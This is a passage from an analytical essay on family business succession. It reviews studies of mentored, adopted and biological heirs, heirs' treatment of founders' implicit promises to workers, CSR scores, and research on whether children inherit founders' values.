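After the succession, return on assets rose by about 0.5 percentage points more at the mentored firms than at the others. The advantage was 0.7 points in the first four years and undetectable from the fifth year on. The benefit was close to zero when the board had no directors from outside the family, and about 1.1 points larger when outsiders held half the seats. In industries where revenue swings widely, the benefit shrank and may have turned into a loss, although the evidence for this is weak. Quarato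 and colleagues argue that a parent's knowledge and contacts are less useful where conditions change quickly.

The definition of mentoring favors a good result. If a father shares the job with his daughter for a year, finds that she is not up to it and stays on, he doesn't count as a mentor, because she never continued alone. The mentored group therefore leaves out many of the failed trials. The comparison group also includes both professional CEOs and heirs who had no such period of overlap, so the 0.5 points is not simply the difference between heirs with and without a mentor.

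The Italian and Norwegian results can both be right. A year or two at the top beside a parent may be enough to meet the main customers and learn why past decisions were made, while ten years as the parent's subordinate may also pass on the parent's habits. In Norway, the outgoing CEO was still on the board after 63 percent of successions by inside sons and 53 percent of those by outside sons. Controlling for this did not change the gap between the two groups, so a parent's continued presence probably isn't what holds inside sons back.

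US evidence also suggests that family firms differ from others when a former CEO becomes board chair. Scheef's *Ownership matters* (2025) studied CEO changes at listed US companies in the S&P 1500 from 2003 to 2022. Greater family control was associated with better performance when the previous CEO was chair and worse performance when the chair was independent. Within family-controlled firms, keeping the predecessor as chair made more difference when the new CEO came from outside the company, perhaps because the predecessor mainly contributes knowledge of the firm that an outsider lacks. But the study covers professional CEOs as well as heirs, and a predecessor may be more willing to stay, or more welcome, when the handover is going smoothly.

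### Adopted heirs in Japan

Japanese business families can also improve the choice of heir by adopting an adult. Japan registered 80,790 adoptions in 2000, and adults accounted for 98 percent of them. An ordinary adoption is a contract in which the adopted person, usually a man, takes and carries on the family's name in return for an inheritance. In business families, he often also marries one of the daughters. A family may adopt an heir because it has no son or thinks its own sons are not good enough.

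At Suzuki, the head of the family adopted Osamu Matsuda, a 28-year-old bank employee, in 1958 and arranged his marriage to a daughter. Matsuda took the family name, joined the company, reached the board at 33 and became president at 48. He later chose a son-in-law, Hirotaka Ono, as his heir over his own son because he considered Ono more capable. At the construction company Kajima, two sons-in-law held the top jobs before the family's biological son became CEO, and the son served for less time than either of them.

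*Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,367 listed Japanese companies from 1962 to 2000. In about 10 percent of successions, control passed to an adopted son or a son-in-law. The researchers grouped these men as non-blood heirs, because families often chose a daughter's husband for business reasons whether or not they adopted him. The table shows average returns on assets, which are not comparable with the operating returns from other countries because the researchers measured earnings before depreciation and estimated the assets' current value.

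| Who ran the company | Average return on assets |
|---|---|
| Founder | 7.1% |
| Adopted son or son-in-law | 5.8% |
| Biological descendant | 4.6% |
| Professional, with the family still a large shareholder | 3.8% |
| Company with no founding family in control | 4.2% |

Some of these differences come from the companies' age, size, debt and industry. After Mehrotra and colleagues adjusted for these, non-blood heirs matched founders on return and market value. Non-blood heirs still earned higher returns than biological heirs, but had no clear lead over them in market value or growth.

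More surprisingly, biological heirs did well too. Their companies had higher market values and grew faster than family companies run by professionals. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that adoption improves the biological heirs as a group, because families can replace the weakest sons and the others work harder to avoid being replaced. It may also motivate managers who have no tie to the family, since the best of them could become the heir. That would be a large reward, because non-blood heirs stayed in charge for 18 years on average, as long as biological heirs, while professionals in family companies stayed about six.

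Adoption thus lets a family choose from many more candidates than its own children and still keep the dynasty. A family that adopts one of its company's managers has had years to observe him, so it avoids much of the difficulty of judging a stranger. But a talented man with good prospects may agree to join only a family whose company is already thriving. In an earlier version of the study, Mehrotra and colleagues used family structure as an instrumental variable and concluded that adopted heirs did raise performance. As with the Danish estimates, this method works only if family structure affects the company in no other way.

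The founder cannot have shaped an adopted heir's values in childhood, because the heir grew up in another household. Some families worry about this. Mehrotra and colleagues quote a woman, interviewed for a 1991 study of business families, who was about to marry an adopted heir. She thought a household needed adopted husbands to survive, but said that as outsiders "they can never be fully trusted", because a man willing to give up his own family's name might put his ambitions before the household's interests. A long career in the company gives the family time to judge an adopted heir's loyalty, although an ambitious man could use that time to learn how to appear loyal.

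### Keeping the founder's beliefs or revising them

Growing up in the firm and working for a parent may be the best way to pass on the founder's beliefs. But if Kustec and colleagues are right about why inside heirs fall behind, it may also leave the heir less able to see when those beliefs are wrong. Van den Steen (2010), whom they cite, modeled companies in which everyone shares the same beliefs and values. In the model, such companies are more efficient at what they already do, but they experiment less and collect less information.

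The model of how values fade can illustrate how outside work might affect an heir's values. The success rates used here are invented, because nobody in this research has measured that effect. Suppose 10 percent of people share a founder's principle, and a child who works only in the family firm adopts it from the founder 60 percent of the time. Counting children who pick it up elsewhere, the chance that the heir holds it is 64 percent. If years in other firms cut the founder's success rate to 40 percent, the chance falls to 46 percent. The firm would gain perhaps 2.5 points of operating return, but the heir would be 18 percentage points less likely to hold the principle.

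The trade-off would be milder if founders could pass on their aims separately from their methods. For example, "We don't abandon a supplier in a bad year" is a principle about what the firm owes others, while "We buy all our steel from one supplier" is a method that may stop working. An heir who learns both from the same parent at work may not tell them apart. Istipliler and colleagues argue that heirs can absorb loyalty to the firm and its people through family conversation at home, and should then get their business experience elsewhere. If so, a founder could have an heir who is both faithful and adaptable. However, the study did not measure loyalty, so its evidence supports only the advice about experience.

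None of these studies measured both an heir's fidelity to the founder's values and the firm's performance, so none can show whether the trade-off exists. The gap reflects the priorities of the field, as Goergen and Mira describe research on the consequences of succession as focused on financial performance, with some work on innovation and companies' social performance. To test the trade-off, researchers would have to measure value drift separately among heirs who had and had not worked elsewhere.

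Without such data, the same behavior can support opposite conclusions. More employees left Norwegian firms when an outside heir took over. Those heirs may have been replacing poor performers whom their parents had been reluctant to replace, or they may have felt less loyalty to the staff than their parents did.

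## How heirs treat the founder's commitments to workers and communities

Whether an heir keeps the founder's promises to workers is a better test of the heir's priorities than staff turnover, because those promises reflect something the founder cared about before the heir arrived. If a founder told workers for 30 years that nobody would lose a job in a slump, the first slump after the handover will show whether the heir is willing to lose money to keep that promise.

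A firm's stated purpose can be hard to reconcile with what it does. In the report of a 2026 conference on family firms, the finance professor Marco Becht gave the example of the Adani Group, an Indian family conglomerate. Its stated vision is "Growth with Goodness", but it is one of the world's largest coal mine operators.

### How an implicit contract works

Most promises to workers are implicit contracts, which no court will enforce. In an invented example, a worker can earn €40,000 a year at an ordinary firm, which lays people off in a slump. Slumps come one year in five, and a worker who loses the job receives €25,000 that year. That adds up to €185,000 over five years. The founder offers €37,000 a year with a promise of no layoffs, which adds up to the same amount without the bad year. Anyone who dislikes risk will prefer the founder's offer.

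The founder gains as well. In each of the four good years the firm saves €3,000 on this worker, or €12,000 in all. In the slump the worker produces only €27,000 worth of goods, so keeping the promise costs €10,000. The founder ends up €2,000 ahead of a firm that pays the going wage and lays people off.

If the founder dies just as a slump begins, the successor can dismiss workers who have already accepted four years of low wages in exchange for job security. That saves €10,000 per worker, or €2 million in a firm with 200 workers. But nobody will believe the firm's promises again, so it will later have to pay €40,000 like everyone else, which is €3,000 more per worker each year. Over three more years this adds up to €9,000, so a hired CEO who expects to leave by then still gains by breaking the promise. An heir who will still be there after four good years would give up €12,000 and does better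 to keep it.

A long stay in the job is enough to make the heir in this example keep the promise, even without loyalty to the workers or to the founder's memory. But the heir would break it if the workers were likely to blame the economy for the layoffs, because the firm could then go on hiring at €37,000.

Bach and Serrano-Velarde (2009), in *The Power of Dynastic Commitment*, give two reasons why a relative might honor a predecessor's promises. The first is that relatives expect to stay longer, so keeping the promises is in their own interest. The second is that their preferences are similar to the predecessor's. Here they quote the economists Shleifer and Summers, who suggested that "offspring could be raised to believe in the company's paternalism", an upbringing that would pass on the predecessor's values.

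### Jobs and pay in France

The best-known evidence that heirs keep such bargains comes from France. Sraer and Thesmar's *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms* (2007) covers companies listed on the French stock market between 1994 and 2000, about two thirds of which were family firms. Family firms run by founders or hired CEOs outperformed companies with no controlling family. Unlike in the US studies, so did those run by the founder's descendants.

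Sraer and Thesmar looked for the reason in how descendants managed labor. Descendants' companies paid lower wages, even after accounting for workers' age and skills, but protected jobs more during industry downturns. This fits the bargain in the example, in which workers accept lower pay in exchange for job security, and suggests that descendants profit when workers trust them to keep their promises.

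Sraer and Thesmar were cautious about claiming that descendants caused the better results. They compared different companies, and a family may keep a company because it is doing well and sell one that is struggling. A stable business in a town with few other employers would also probably have low wages and steady jobs, whoever ran it.

Bach and Serrano-Velarde came closer to isolating the heir's role by following the same firms through a change of CEO. Their working paper covers more than 20,000 French firms that each changed CEO once between 1997 and 2002. A relative took over in about a fifth of them. The researchers identified relatives by the CEOs' names, so they could not tell sons-in-law from hired managers. This probably makes relatives and outsiders look more alike than they were.

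The researchers focused on managers, reasoning that they have the most invested in the firm and the most to lose from a change at the top. In the two years before the succession, managers' departure rates were already about 3 percentage points lower in firms where a relative was about to take over. In the two years afterwards, the gap was more than 5 points. After controlling for firm size, age, industry and earlier departures, the researchers estimated that a family succession lowered the departure rate by 3.4 points compared with the arrival of an outsider. In exchange, senior managers got smaller raises. Before the succession, their annual raises were 1.5 points smaller in the firms that chose relatives, and the difference grew to more than 2.5 points afterwards.

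The working paper calls these departures layoffs, but the payroll records show only that someone left, not why, and some of the managers may have quit. The published version, *CEO Identity and Labor Contracts* (Bach and Serrano-Velarde, 2015), calls them job separations. It reports up to 25 percent fewer separations and 20 percent lower wage growth under relatives than under outsiders. The difference in separations was larger where labor markets were more "frictional", meaning roughly that people who lose a job take longer to find another. That fits the idea of a bargain, since a manager who could quickly find equivalent work has little reason to accept lower pay for security.

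The results agree with the Danish finding of fewer dismissals under relatives, but not with Pérez-González, who found no measurable difference in job cuts among US companies. His measure, employees per dollar of assets, would not change if a firm replaced half its managers. Another possibility is that American workers never had such a promise.

Bach and Serrano-Velarde describe two ways in which the family's choice of successor could distort their comparison. An owner who knows that cuts are coming might put a son in charge because the staff will accept them from him. Or the family might hire an outsider to avoid making the cuts itself. In the second case, the hired CEO is recorded as breaking the founder's promise, even though the heirs who own the firm hired that CEO to do it. The comparison could therefore give heirs too much credit for keeping promises if it ignores who appointed the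 professionals.

### What workers give up

Payroll data from Italy suggest that workers at family firms give up more pay than their job security is worth to them. Pagano (2026), in *How Do Family Firms Treat Workers?*, summarizes evidence that Italian family firms pay less than other firms, even after adjusting for worker quality and firm productivity. Their employees also get fewer promotions and a smaller raise with each one.

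Di Porto, Pagano and colleagues (2024), in *Careers and Wages in Family Firms*, found that about half of the wage gap arises because family firms employ workers who would earn less anywhere. Little of the rest reflects compensating differentials, meaning lower pay in exchange for something workers value, such as a safe job. They propose instead that families want to stay in control and keep the top jobs for themselves, which creates a glass ceiling for everyone else.

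An employee who is unlikely to lose their job or get a better one may see the heir as loyal, selfish or both. The French finding that heirs more often fill management posts by promoting their own staff and the Italian finding of fewer promotions can both be true. If fewer managers leave, fewer posts fall vacant, so a firm can fill every vacancy from within and still promote rarely.

Labor law may explain part of the disagreement about pay. IZA World of Labor's *Working in family firms* concludes that family firms insure workers through implicit contracts where labor market regulation is limited, and Lemos and Scur suggested on VoxDev that such commitments may be even stronger in emerging economies. A family's promise of job security adds less where the law already makes dismissal difficult, so workers there should be willing to give up less pay for it. But France also protects employees heavily,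 and the French studies still found both greater job security and lower pay in family firms.

The founder's promise to workers usually covers their jobs but not their wages. Pagano cites his own work with Ellul and Schivardi (2018), which found that family firms can cut pay more readily when business is bad, and a study by Bena and colleagues (2025), which found that owners with less diversified wealth offer their employees less insurance. An heir who has borrowed heavily to buy out two sisters may share all the principles of a founder who had no debts, but still be unable to keep paying 200 idle workers through a recession.

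Pagano links the drawbacks for workers more closely to family control than to family ownership. Similarly, Sousa (2026) found in *Do Family Businesses Offer Better Working Conditions?* that employees' well-being in Brazilian firms depended more on the family's role in governance and management than on the firm's identity as a family business. An heir who only collects dividends therefore probably affects workers less, for better or worse, than one who chooses the managers.

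But the Italian study compares family firms with other firms, so it does not show what changed when an heir took over. The glass ceiling may date from the founder's time, in which case an heir who maintains it would be continuing the founder's practice.

### Social responsibility scores

For commitments beyond the workforce, researchers mostly rely on ratings of corporate social responsibility (CSR), which score companies on how they treat employees, customers, the environment and the community. HEC Paris' *Beyond the Listed Few* found that family firms did better than others on social measures in three of the four countries it covered, including Italy, and that their lead was widest on labor management. A firm can evidently have calm relations with its staff while paying them less than they would earn elsewhere.

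In *CSR and Family CEO*, Meier and Schier (2020) compared the CEOs of family and nonfamily firms using data from 2008 to 2011. Family CEOs were associated with higher scores for both the treatment of employees and conduct toward people outside the company. Hired CEOs in family firms tended to be associated with lower scores on both.

One reading is that relatives feel bound by the family's commitments and hired managers do not. Meier and Schier acknowledge that the difference could also arise because a family may bring in a new CEO after poor results, when there is less money to spend on good causes. Because they compared CEOs at different companies, their results cannot show whether any heir was more or less generous than the founder.

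They also found that the associations changed with the CEO's age. They interpret this as a shift in the family's priorities, with CEOs moving toward conventional levels of responsibility as succession comes to matter more. If so, values can change within one person's career as well as between generations. A researcher comparing an heir with the founder would have to decide whether to use the founder's priorities at 45 or at 70.

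*The Impact of Management Succession on Corporate Social Responsibility* (2022), a Chinese study, follows 701 listed family firms from 2009 to 2018. In 157 of them, a member of the younger generation took up a senior position. After the younger generation arrived, these firms' CSR scores rose relative to those of family firms that had no succession. The statistical evidence for an increase was strongest for the environment and contributions to society, and weakest for responsibility to shareholders.

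If anything, these results show the heirs departing from what the founders did, in a direction that outsiders tend to applaud, so they are not evidence that the heirs kept the founders' commitments. The study offers several reasons why heirs might care more. Many founders had little schooling and started with nothing when officials and banks distrusted private business, so they put survival first. Their children grew up rich, often studied abroad and inherited firms that could afford to be generous. But a founder who lived long enough might also have become more generous once the firm was safe.

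The overall score can also rise even if an heir breaks a particular promise. Employees account for 15 percent of it and contributions to society for 20 percent. If both parts use the same scale, a firm whose employee score fell by 10 points and whose social score rose by 10 would gain half a point overall. An heir could dismiss some of the founder's oldest workers, donate to a school and still raise the firm's overall score.

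### Generosity as a way to win acceptance

A new heir has practical reasons to look responsible, because employees, lenders and officials who know the founder may suspect that the heir got the job only by birth. Charitable giving is a quick way to win them over. Pan and colleagues (2018) found that Chinese family firms gave more to charity around a succession, and explained the increase partly as a way to make the successor visible.

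Other results in the 2022 study support this reading more strongly than its main result does. CSR scores rose more at firms that planned to borrow from banks and at firms whose heirs had political connections. According to the study, four state-owned banks held more than 70 percent of the country's credit funds, so a firm that wants a loan has reason to please the government. Political connections are also hard to inherit in full, and an heir who wants to keep them can help officials pay for local projects.

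The study counts a succession as soon as a younger relative joins the board, even if the founder still runs the firm. The results were much the same whether the heir had become chair or CEO or had only become a director. If the heir's own convictions were responsible, one would expect a larger change when the heir had the power to act on them. This pattern, too, makes more sense if the family as a whole, perhaps led by the founder, was improving its image ahead of the handover.

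Neither detail is conclusive. Heirs with political connections may have acquired a sincere sense of public duty along with those connections, and a junior director who is also the owner's daughter may have plenty of influence. Following the firms for longer could show which motive is at work, because an heir who gives to gain acceptance can stop once accepted, whereas one who gives out of conviction should continue. The study covers only two years after the succession, which is too short to tell. According to the study, firms may also have changed their behavior in anticipation of the handover, and the link between succession and CSR is a possible association, not a proven effect.

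### Independence and the olive oil mills

Many founders are also committed to keeping the firm independent, and there is evidence on this across several generations. Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, studied 1,237 family-owned olive oil mills in southern Spain over 54 years. Each family could give up control of its mill by joining a cooperative, or stay independent and face a greater risk of poor results or failure.

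As the researchers expected, families accepted that danger to protect their socioemotional wealth. The researchers also expected the family's attachment to weaken in stages. Families were least willing to give up control while the founding family owned and managed the mill, more willing once it had passed to an extended family that still managed it, and most willing when the extended family owned it but employed professional managers.

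This is perhaps the closest the research comes to measuring value drift, because it tracks the same choice across successive stages of ownership. Selection makes the pattern more convincing. The families that cared least about independence would have joined early, so those that reached the later stages without joining should have been unusually attached to independence, yet they were still more willing to join than founders were.

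But a family can become more willing to give up control even if none of its members values it less. Suppose joining the cooperative is worth €10,000 a year to the mill's owners, and running an independent mill gives the person in charge satisfaction worth €15,000 a year. A founder who owns and runs the whole mill will refuse to join. Two generations later, three cousins own equal shares and one of them runs the mill. The other two would each gain about €3,300 a year from joining and lose nothing, so they outvote the third, who may love the mill as much as the founder did. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues note that ownership becomes more dispersed as families grow.

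The mills also show that a founder's commitments can conflict. Staying independent makes the mill more likely to fail, and if it fails, its workers lose their jobs. An heir who joins the cooperative gives up the mill's independence but may save those jobs. Whether that heir has been faithful to the founder depends on which commitment the founder would have put first.

### Inferring motives from a kept promise

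An heir may keep a promise to workers because they share the founder's values, want to protect the family's name, or find it profitable. These motives lead to different conduct only in unusual circumstances. An heir motivated by profit would likely break the promise when the firm is about to close, and one concerned about the family's name would likely break it when nobody will find out. Only an heir who shares the founder's values has a reason to keep paying a small pension to a former foreman who has no legal claim to it and nobody to complain to.

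Research on succession has largely ignored such cases, partly because large datasets seldom capture them. The closest evidence is the French result on frictional labor markets, which shows that relatives' firms differ most from others where employees value job security most. A profit motive would explain this, since workers there will accept a larger pay cut for a safe job, but so would concern for the workers, since dismissal harms them most there.

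It is also hard to know what the founder promised. Bach and Serrano-Velarde observed low departure rates and slow raises before the handover and inferred an implicit contract from them. But the founder may have just disliked confrontation, in which case an heir who keeps everyone on is continuing a habit rather than keeping a promise. Or the founder may have wanted the heir to make cuts he could not face making himself. A man who kept 300 people employed through two recessions might have privately told his daughter to close the second plant as soon as he was gone, and someone looking only at the payroll records would wrongly conclude that she had broken his commitment to the workers.

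## Surveys and interviews on whether heirs share the founder's values

Researchers have to ask heirs what they believe, because payroll records show only what they did. Economists have asked thousands of parents and children in ordinary families the same questions, but hardly anyone has done this with founders and their heirs. Most of the evidence from business families therefore comes from interviews, and in the older firms the founder died long before anyone could interview them.

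### How alike parents and children are

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes*, compared German parents with their adult children on willingness to take risks and trust in other people, two attitudes that affect how anyone runs a business. They used data from a national survey with separate interviews for each adult in a household. People rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and said how far they agreed with three statements about trust, such as that people can generally be trusted. In earlier experiments, answers to these questions had predicted what people did with real money.

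The researchers estimated how much a child's attitude varies with each parent's, holding the other parent's constant and measuring all attitudes in standard deviations. For willingness to take risks, the coefficients were 0.165 for mothers and 0.157 for fathers, among 3,331 children. For trust, they were 0.243 for mothers and 0.161 for fathers, among 3,327 children.

Suppose both parents are one standard deviation more willing to take risks than average, ahead of about 84 percent of people. Their child should be about 0.32 standard deviations above average. But the parents' answers account for only 7 percent of the variation among children, so children of such parents still differ widely. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this child has a 63 percent chance of being above average, compared with 50 percent for a child picked at random. The chance of being at least as willing to take risks as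 the parents is 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for a random child. For trust, the corresponding chances for the child of two such parents are 67 and 26 percent.

A founder is usually only one of the two parents. When Dohmen and colleagues left the other parent out, the coefficient for risk rose by about half, to roughly 0.24 for a father, because couples tend to have similar attitudes. At that value, a founder two standard deviations bolder than average would have children about half a standard deviation bolder than average. Each child would have about a 6 percent chance of being at least as bold as the founder, compared with about 2 percent for a stranger.

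These figures probably understate the resemblance between relatives. Someone who rates themselves a 6 today may answer 4 next month, and this noise makes relatives look less alike than they are. If lasting differences between people explained 60 percent of the variation in answers, a measured correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.4.

Parents and children may also agree just because they live among the same people. To test this, Dohmen and colleagues paired each child with a randomly chosen adult from the parents' generation in the same region, and repeated the pairing 500 times. Children resembled these adults a little, but their resemblance to their own parents was clearly stronger. Parents who were bold drivers but cautious with money also tended to have children with the same combination, which would be unlikely if relatives just used the 0-to-10 scale in similar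 ways.

Firstborn children resembled their parents in risk-taking slightly more than their younger siblings did. The parent-child correlation fell by 0.02 to 0.03 with each step down the birth order. A founder who always picks the eldest may therefore gain a little continuity, but would probably gain more by choosing among several children based on their views.

The resemblance could come from genes, imitation or deliberate teaching. In 2008 the researchers thought their data could not separate these causes. In the published version (2012), they concluded that upbringing plays an important part and that some characteristics of parents and families make it more effective.

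The children in the German data were 25 on average, much younger than most people who take over a firm. Their age may matter because research reviewed in *Transgenerational value transmission in business-owning families* (Kupangwa, Farrington and Venter, 2023) suggests that adolescents often explore values that differ from those at home, then move back toward their parents' values as they take on adult roles. A founder who judges an heir's values at 19 may therefore be judging too early.

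### Patience, generosity and spite

Chowdhury, Sutter and Zimmermann (2022), in *Economic Preferences across Generations and Family Clusters*, measured willingness to take risks and also how people treat strangers, which is closer to a moral value. They ran experiments with 542 families in rural Bangladesh, including 907 children aged 6 to 16. Each family member made decisions for real rewards, in a separate room from the others.

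The researchers measured patience by offering choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. They measured social preferences by asking each person to make four decisions about how to divide rewards with an anonymous stranger. They classed people as altruistic if they always chose the option that gave the stranger more, and as spiteful if they always chose the option that gave the stranger less, even when this reduced their own reward.

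The table shows correlations within families.

| Preference | Mother and child | Father and child | Husband and wife | Siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Willingness to take risks | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Altruism | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Selfishness | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Spitefulness | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Except for spitefulness, the correlations between parents and children are about as low as in Germany or lower. The correlations for risk are less certain because a misunderstanding during fieldwork left the researchers with data on only half the children. To measure patience, the researchers gave adults 18 choices and children six between a smaller payment and a larger, later one. After adjusting for schooling, income and personality, each additional patient choice by a mother was associated with 0.048 more patient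 choices by her child, and each one by a father with 0.036 more. If one pair of parents always waited for the larger payment and another pair never did, the first pair's child would be expected to make about 1.5 more patient choices out of six.

Having an altruistic mother more than doubled a child's chance of being altruistic, from 7 percent to about 17 percent. Even so, about five out of six children of altruistic mothers would not be altruistic by this test.

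Spitefulness ran strongly in families, but spouses resembled each other in it as much as mothers and children did. Spouses do not share genes or an upbringing. Chowdhury and colleagues think they are alike because families in rural Bangladesh, who usually arrange the marriages, look for a similar partner. Shared circumstances, such as hardship or a long quarrel with neighbors, could also make spouses alike, and could make children resemble their parents without any teaching. The link between parents and children remained strong after the researchers accounted for parenting styles and other people in the village, but they could not rule out every shared influence.

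The same problem arises with founders and heirs. Both may distrust banks because one taught the other, or because they were both working at the firm when its bank let it down. In the second case, they may stop agreeing once the firm has a better bank.

Both studies also found that mothers matter about as much as fathers, though in Germany mothers mattered more for trust. A founder's spouse therefore probably influences the heir's outlook as much as the founder does, even without working in the firm. Research on succession has mostly compared heirs with the departing CEO and ignored the other parent.

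Founders may pass on their values more successfully than these averages suggest. Boehnke and colleagues (2009), whom Kupangwa and colleagues cite, found that parents and children resemble each other more when the family's position on a value is far from society's. This fits Bisin and Verdier's prediction that parents with rare convictions try harder to pass them on. Founders with several children can also hand the firm to the one who agrees with them most. The surveys of ordinary families reflect neither advantage, so they are better evidence about founders' children in general than about the child who gets the firm.

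### From the founder's habits to the firm's

A founder can also pass values to the firm itself. In an influential 1983 account, the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein described how founders begin with beliefs about what makes a business succeed and hire people who are willing to work that way. If the firm does well, employees come to treat those beliefs as proven and eventually take them for granted. Schein thought founders teach more through what they check regularly, how they react in a crisis, and whom they promote or dismiss than through formal statements. For example, staff will learn to care about costs if the founder says quality comes first but asks only about costs every Monday.

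On this account, an heir can take over a firm that still acts on the founder's values without sharing them. The firm may follow an old principle for years because of its purchasing rules, promotion criteria and long-serving managers. An interviewer who hears that the firm treats suppliers fairly might wrongly credit the heir with a conviction held by the head of purchasing. An heir who shares the founder's principles can also inherit managers who never shared them.

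Ruf, Graffius and colleagues (2020), in *Back to the Roots*, surveyed owner-managers of 1,003 German family firms about their values. They used a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which briefly describes various people and asks how similar the respondent is to each. Schwartz groups the answers into ten basic values and arranges these along two dimensions. People who give priority to openness to change, such as independence and excitement, tend to care less about preserving tradition and the existing order, which Schwartz calls conservation, and people who give priority to the welfare of others tend to care less about their own status and success.

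The researchers then related these values to five parts of socioemotional wealth: keeping family control, identifying with the firm, maintaining ties with employees and the community, being emotionally attached to the firm, and passing it to the next generation. They linked conservation values to all five parts, and other values, including some that are opposites in Schwartz's scheme, to particular parts.

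Ruf and colleagues interpret this as values driving behavior. Behavior could also shape values, since someone who has spent 20 years defending a family firm may come to value tradition because of it. Either way, the survey measured the values of the current owner-managers, not their predecessors'. Even if later generations scored the same on average as founders, that would not show that heirs had inherited their parents' values. If half of all founders put tradition first and half put independence first, and every heir chose the opposite of their parent, the averages for founders and heirs would still be identical.

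The questionnaire could detect this if each founder and heir filled it in separately. It would still miss much of what a founder cares about, because the values it measures are very general. A rule such as "never lay off workers in a slump" might count as concern for others, a wish for stability, or both. An heir could therefore match the founder on all ten values and still abandon the rule that mattered most to the founder.

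### Eight families in Austria

Luft, Heider and colleagues, in *From transmission to co-creation* (2025), interviewed 23 people aged 18 to 83 from eight Austrian business families. They asked what people were proud of and how their families argued and talked to each other. They classified the values in the answers with Schwartz's scheme and traced who had influenced whom. They write in a summary for practitioners, *From 'Passing Down' to 'Building Up'* (2025), that they had expected mostly continuity and were surprised by how much had changed.

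The researchers sorted the results into continuity, where a value persists, and inversion, where a later generation reverses it. In one family, a grandfather valued power. His daughter, who had lived under his authority, came to value autonomy instead, and her children kept that value because it was still useful to them. The researchers also identified four ways in which generations deal with each other's values: recognizing them as legitimate, negotiating over them, adopting them or reinterpreting them. Influence can run in both directions, so a founder may adopt a value from a child.

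*Family values*, an article by Tarek el Sehity, one of the researchers, gives two more examples. The heir to a meat-processing plant objected to slaughtering animals and launched a line of plant-based products. In another family, the founder had been secretive and controlling, but the third generation made openness and feedback part of how the company works. Fairness, sustainability and trust, by contrast, often lasted from one generation to the next.

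We would expect a similar pattern if families were simply drifting toward the rest of society. Most Austrians would probably say they value fairness and trust, so an heir is likely to hold these values whoever the parents were. Few people today would openly defend secrecy and one-man rule. Under the transmission formula, a widely shared value survives even when parents teach it badly, while a rare one fades. The interviews include no comparison with other Austrians of the same age, so they cannot show how much of the continuity came from the families.

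*Multigenerational family firms*, a second article by el Sehity, reports that values often remained consistent with the founding generation's, and that the critical reorientation typically came between the second and third generations. That would be good news for a founder mainly concerned with what the children will do.

The sample is too small to support much confidence in this. The article mistakenly describes it as 23 family firms, but the paper's abstract reports 23 interviews across eight families, or about three per family. The families had between two and six generations of leadership, so at least one had not reached a third generation, and at most seven could show a change between the second and the third.

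The timing may also depend on who was alive to be interviewed. In an older family, the second generation has to describe the founder's values as well as its own. An 80-year-old daughter who loved her father may remember his values as close to hers, whereas she and her son can both describe their disagreements firsthand. The interviews would then show harmony between the first and second generations and conflict between the second and third, even if both handovers had involved the same amount of change.

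### Scotland and South Africa

Bika, Rosa and Karakas (2019), in *Multilayered Socialization Processes in Transgenerational Family Firms*, studied one Scottish construction firm across four generations. They argue that most earlier researchers treated values as passing only from older relatives to younger ones. In their account, heirs also learn from friends, employees and others outside the family, whose expectations can conflict with the family's. Heirs learn from their own experience of changes in markets and society too, which may require them to unlearn the family's old values and replace them.

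Bika and colleagues expect the balance between learning from older relatives and learning from experience to depend on how fast the world around the firm is changing. When conditions are stable, the relatives' teaching works well, and what the grandfather knew about builders and customers remains useful. When change is rapid, heirs rely more on experience, and older relatives may have to learn from them. Bika and colleagues say a single case can develop a theory but not establish a general one. Their account implies that founders' values should last longer in slow-moving industries, a prediction others could test.

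Kupangwa and colleagues studied seven indigenous Black South African business families and report that the generations perceived their values to be similar. They also report four conditions that help a family pass on its values: authoritarian parenting, a loving and close family, steady encouragement of children's independence, and a willingness to remain true to the family's own values when society's differ.

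The finding on authoritarian parenting is surprising, because other research cited in the study suggests that rigid parents create an emotional distance that makes children less likely to accept their values. Strictness may work differently in another culture or when combined with affection. But the researchers identified these conditions in families that described themselves as successful at passing on values. To tell whether strictness makes a difference, they would need to compare how common strict parents are in these families and in families whose children rejected all their parents' values.

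### Erosion or renewal

Kupangwa and colleagues and Luft and colleagues disagree about what counts as successfully passing on values. Kupangwa and colleagues, the South African researchers, treat values as something a family owns and can lose. They judge transmission by whether the younger generation accepts the older one's values and how similar the two become, so a difference between founder and heir counts as a loss. They suggest that founders' failure to pass on values may help explain why so many indigenous African businesses fail.

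The Austrian researchers think values are alive only if each generation works them out again. They tell older relatives that a change in priorities can be "a healthy renewal, not a betrayal". Their summary for practitioners compares a family's values to a plant whose flowers may look different while its roots stay the same.

A single interview can support both the view that values erode under heirs and the view that heirs renew them. One Austrian successor told the researchers, "My father never shared the financials with me", and explained that this was why transparency had become a key principle after the handover. A reader could argue that this shows erosion, because the father valued discretion and the heir abandoned it, or that it shows renewal, because the heir's principle grew out of life in the family firm and perhaps also because father and heir both wanted the firm to be well run.

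The disagreement is partly about how broadly to describe a value. The heir to the meat plant broke with the founder's value if it was "We make the best sausages in the region", but followed it if it was "We build new businesses". el Sehity uses the broader description and writes that the change sustained the firm's entrepreneurial vision. But almost any profitable change would sustain a vision described so broadly. To test whether the founder's values survived, someone would have to write them down in advance, in enough detail to tell whether an heir had broken with them.

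The other part is whether influence counts as transmission. A founder who asks whether the heir will share certain convictions is asking about agreement, and an heir can be shaped by those convictions and still reject them. The Austrian researchers are right that a daughter who values autonomy because her father was domineering has values rooted in the family, but her father did not want to pass on a dislike of being told what to do.

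The renewal view has a better case when the founder's rule no longer serves its purpose. A founder who never borrowed because the local bank was crooked may have cared about keeping the firm safe. An heir who borrows from an honest bank to replace dangerous machinery breaks the rule but still serves that aim. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), whom Kupangwa and colleagues cite, divide the way children acquire values into two steps. The child has to understand the parent's message correctly and then decide whether to accept it. An heir who keeps the rule against borrowing without knowing the reason has failed at the first step, even though the founder would see no debt in the accounts and think the heir perfectly loyal. Inside heirs who absorb the family's beliefs at work may be especially prone to this mistake.

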